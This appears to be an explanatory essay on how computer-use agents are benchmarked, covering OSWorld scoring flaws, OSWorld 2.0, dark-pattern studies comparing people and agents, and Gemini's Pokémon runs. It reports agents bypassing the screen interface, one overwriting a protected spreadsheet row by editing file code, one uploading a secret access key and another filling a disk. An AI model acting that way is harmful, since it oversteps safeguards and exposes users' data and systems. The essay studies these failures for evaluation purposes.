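In July 2025 XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test that addressed more than 300 problems. By August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the top agent had reached 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% in a category for models that get no page structure and no special way to run code. Both scores are well above the students' 72%, but the students attempted the tasks before the revision, and problems with the test may have caused some of their failures.

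### What the tasks require

In 2025 an Epoch AI researcher went through every OSWorld task, and a second checked a random sample. They concluded that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal. In another 30%, it could replace much of the intended clicking with commands and short programs. For example, one task is to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which takes a few lines of code.

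Agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher than agents without them. But an agent without these tools may still run code instead of clicking through menus. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software for editing spreadsheets with code, although its harness included no tools for running code. The 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 may therefore include some tasks it did by typing commands into a terminal on the screen.

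The same score can reflect skill with screens or skill with code, which is a problem of construct validity. Most of the tasks are also short, with a median of six actions and only about 12% needing more than 20.

Scoring errors also make the results harder to interpret. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors. If that were still true, an agent scoring 90% would have little room left to improve. Some checks were too strict, such as one that required a car rental to start at noon when the instructions gave only the date. Others were too lenient. An agent asked to zoom out of a spreadsheet slightly would pass even if it zoomed out to 10%, which is too small to read.

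Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 attempts that five such tests had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In most of these cases the scoring program had rejected a valid result, and in the rest the task itself was broken. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many passes were wrong.

One remedy is to grade the steps as well as the result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this version, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The lower score could mean that some correct results came from faulty work. But it isn't necessarily more accurate, because a list of subgoals may penalise an agent for taking a valid route that the list doesn't describe.

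### Longer tasks and the latest scores

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), in June. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent claims travel expenses by matching emailed receipts with bank charges, while a new email may arrive and change what it should claim. Two people completed each task to check that it was possible, and their times indicate how difficult it is. These times don't provide a human success rate, so a score on OSWorld 2.0 can't be compared with "human level" as a score on the original can.

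Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent completes a task only if it passes all of them, but it gets a partial score for those it passes. The table combines the launch result with later figures from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, Steel.dev and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Best result at launch |
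| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25% | 69.56% | Public leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Public leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | Only tasks that work offline |

Test conditions can affect scores as much as the choice of model does. Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 77.67% on the leaderboard but 70.2% on the offline tasks. Astra scored 72.6% on the same offline tasks, slightly above Opus 5's offline score but five points below its leaderboard score. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it describes in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as better at computer use.

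The two kinds of score together reveal something that neither shows alone. Claude Opus 5 got full credit on the 44.33% of tasks that it completed. To reach an average of 77.67%, it must have earned about 60% of the credit on the others:

(77.67 − 44.33) ÷ (100 − 44.33) ≈ 0.60

When the agent failed, it had therefore typically completed more than half of the task. Someone who needs an expense claim accepted may get no benefit from that, but a program with no grasp of the task would be unlikely to get so far.

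### Agents that go around the screen

*OSWorld 2.0* is intended to test the use of graphical programs, but agents differ in how much they use them. About 37% of Claude Opus 4.7's effort went to the visible interface and another 37% to code, files and direct requests to other software. For GPT-5.5, the share for code, files and direct requests was 78%. These figures come from a single run of each model. Across their attempts, the two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, for example by extracting information from a web page's internal data.

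In one purchasing task, an agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook while colleagues sent messages that changed the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the code inside the workbook file and overwrote a protected row. Spreadsheet programs protect rows to prevent accidental changes, but the protection only applies to edits made in the program. Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the interface and kept the workbook intact, but it missed one approval.

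Designers build many such safeguards into software for people, and an agent that doesn't use the software the way people do loses these safeguards as well as the visual cues. Its success is then better evidence of independent ability, because it relied less on help from the designers. Without the safeguards, it can also make mistakes that would be difficult for a person using the program to make.

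How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to whether it is easy for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* counts a task as easy for people if a skilled person needs less than half an hour, and as easy for agents if five models earned more than 70% of the credit on average. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard for agents.

In one booking task, a pop-up advertisement drifted across the screen. The agent could see the close button in its screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. A person would follow the button with their eyes. The agent failed because it worked from still screenshots, so the failure is weak evidence that the model didn't understand what a pop-up is or how to close one.

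### Misleading designs

If agents respond to pages as people do, they should fall for the same tricks. A *dark pattern*, such as a pre-ticked box for extra insurance, is a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) tested people and agents on the same pages. Its browser extension inserted 123 dark patterns into 55 real websites as the pages loaded. Twenty-nine people, with a median age of 25, each did 10 to 20 shopping tasks in what the researchers called a simulated online shopping experiment. Afterwards, 25 of them said they believed the patterns came from the websites themselves.

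Five agents did the same kinds of task. The table shows how often people and agents avoided each pattern.

| Dark pattern | People | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Making the unwanted option more prominent | 100% | 95–100% |
| Implying that an unrelated action is required | 92% | 83–92% |
| Fake reviews or signs of popularity | 91% | 93–94% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86% | 66–100% |
| Wording that shames users for refusing | 85% | 83–97% |
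| Advertisement disguised as part of the page | 60% | 45–84% |
| Confusing wording | 47% | 34–52% |
| Option selected in advance | 44% | 13–37% |
| Hidden costs or other information | 18% | 8–15% |
| All patterns | 67.5% | 62.4–68.3% |

People and agents did about equally well overall, and both fell for the same three patterns most often. All five agents left preselected options in place more often than people did, but no difference between people and an individual agent on a single pattern was statistically significant.

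*DECEPTICON* (2025) reports a much larger gap between people and agents. Its 200 human participants fell for dark patterns in 31.0% of cases on generated websites and 33.4% on real ones, while agents did so in over 70% of cases on both. The people in *SusBench* fell for them at almost the same rate, 32.5%, so the two studies differ mainly in their results for agents.

The studies may disagree partly because they tested different mixtures of patterns. In *SusBench*, the share of patterns that people and agents avoided ranged from about 11% to 99% depending on the type, so a different mixture could produce a very different average. The studies also used different agents and pages. Neither overall figure is a fixed property of agents, and the close match in *SusBench* might not appear elsewhere.

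### Same model, different weaknesses

*SusBench* includes the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, in two harnesses. One gave it only screenshots. The other also gave it the page's code and drew boxes on the screenshot around the things it could click.

| Pattern avoided | Screenshots only | Screenshots and page code |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up advertisement | 65.5% | 93.1% |
| Disguised advertisement | 83.9% | 46.7% |

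Guo and colleagues examined the recordings to find out why. Some pop-ups had a close button that was hard to see, but the second harness drew a box around it. On a page with a disguised advertisement, that harness put a box around the fake button and left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. The model given only screenshots saw the label and the button together.

Each figure comes from only about 30 attempts, and the harnesses differed in other ways, but the reversal suggests that the agent's weaknesses depended heavily on how the harness presented the page. The screenshot-only version also had more trouble with pop-ups than people did, although both had to find the button visually.

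### Why similar mistakes need not have similar causes

Several participants said that they hardly read pop-ups and dismissed them by reflex, which could explain why confusing wording misled them. Agents failed on confusing wording about as often, but inattention is a less likely explanation for their mistakes because an agent receives the whole text and has no reason to hurry.

In some cases the page alone may explain the similarity. For example, a hidden fee appeared only after the shopper clicked a line of text, and the researchers counted not clicking as a failure. Any shopper who does only what the task requires will miss such a fee, whether or not they think like a person.

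Human writing is another possible source of the mistake. A model has learned from many web pages and instructions in which people press the main button and leave the other settings alone. If it follows that pattern, it will leave a pre-ticked insurance box ticked. A person may end up with the same insurance for a different reason, because they did not notice the box.

*DECEPTICON* also found that dark patterns worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more. People who take more care should be harder to trick, so this result is evidence against the idea that agents and people fail for the same reason.

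Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking each shopper at the end to list what was in the basket without looking. Someone who had overlooked the insurance would leave it out. An agent that listed it had noticed it and kept it anyway. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents could help designers find manipulative pages, but they warn that agents lack the emotions, tiredness and changing attention that affect people.

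Unlike the masking experiments, *SusBench* also doesn't compare an agent's behavior with and without the feature being tested. An agent that turns down a subscription that comes with fake reviews may have resisted the reviews, or it may turn down every subscription. Showing it the same offer without the reviews would reveal how much difference they make. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for misleading charts. Each task has an honest and a misleading version with the same steps, available actions and scoring, so a difference in the agent's behavior can be attributed to the chart.

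### Pokémon and the harness

Long video games take an agent far longer than any of these tasks. In 2025 an independent developer streamed Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, a role-playing game in which the player explores a region and trains creatures to fight. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report describes two complete runs, the first taking 813 hours and the second 406.5. The developer was still changing the harness during the first run, so the shorter time of the second run can't be attributed to the model alone.

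The harness helped the model a good deal. It passed on information from the game's memory and kept a map of the places the model had visited. The model could also call on two specialised helpers, one for finding routes and one for puzzles about pushing boulders. Both were copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with their own instructions, so they added structure to the agent but no outside intelligence.

The model had trouble reading the game's screen. When the developer removed the pictures for part of the game, the model played about as well as before. It was getting through a game designed for human eyes mostly without relying on the pictures, much like an agent that installs an extension by typing a command. Its success is therefore poor evidence that it understood the drawings as a child would.

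### Guides and a forgiving game

Published guides can help or mislead an agent. Ashok and colleagues found that leading models know the official Pokémon games well. But Gemini sometimes used knowledge from the wrong game. In a later remake, the player needs tea to get past the thirsty guards outside Saffron City. Gemini spent many hours looking for tea in the original game, which has none.

That mistake is good evidence that the model was drawing on text about Pokémon in its training data, because it could not have learned about the tea from the original game. A person who had played only the remake might make the same mistake, though most people would probably give up the search sooner.

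The game's design also makes it likely that a persistent player will finish. A player who loses a battle loses some money and returns to a safe place, but keeps all their creatures and the experience those creatures have gained. Winning easy battles makes the creatures stronger, and there is no time limit, so a player can often get past a difficult opponent by training for longer instead of finding a better strategy. Finishing the game shows that an agent can keep making progress over a very long period, but the number of hours or actions it needs is better evidence of how well it plays.

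It would be a mistake to try to divide the credit into percentages. The map is useless without a model to read it, and the model might never have finished without the map. Researchers can instead change one thing at a time and measure the effect:

| Change | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Use another model in the same harness | The model's contribution |
| Remove the map or the helpers | The harness's contribution |
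| Play a new game with the same controls and kinds of rules | The value of published guides |
| Make every defeat end the game | The value of the forgiving design |

GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from such a comparison, in which only the harness changed. A full run of Pokémon takes so long that few people would repeat it under all these conditions.

### What long tasks reveal

Some weaknesses appear only in long tasks. As Gemini's record of the game grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans. In the first results from *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

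Everyday software also presents agents with problems that a puzzle designer might not think to include. One agent in *OSWorld 2.0* sent a project to a shared website without noticing that a file in it contained a secret access key. Another saw that a computer had about 398 megabytes of space left and still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which helped fill the disk. An agent could make either mistake and still finish its task, and a test that checked only the requested result would miss both.

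Such observations are weak because many things vary at once and repeating them is expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in its best run on *OSWorld 2.0*. But a researcher doesn't always need to repeat a whole run to add a control. A Pokémon game running on a computer can be saved at any point, so a researcher could save it just before the guards and restart from there many times, with and without the map, or with a guard who wants something that no guide mentions.
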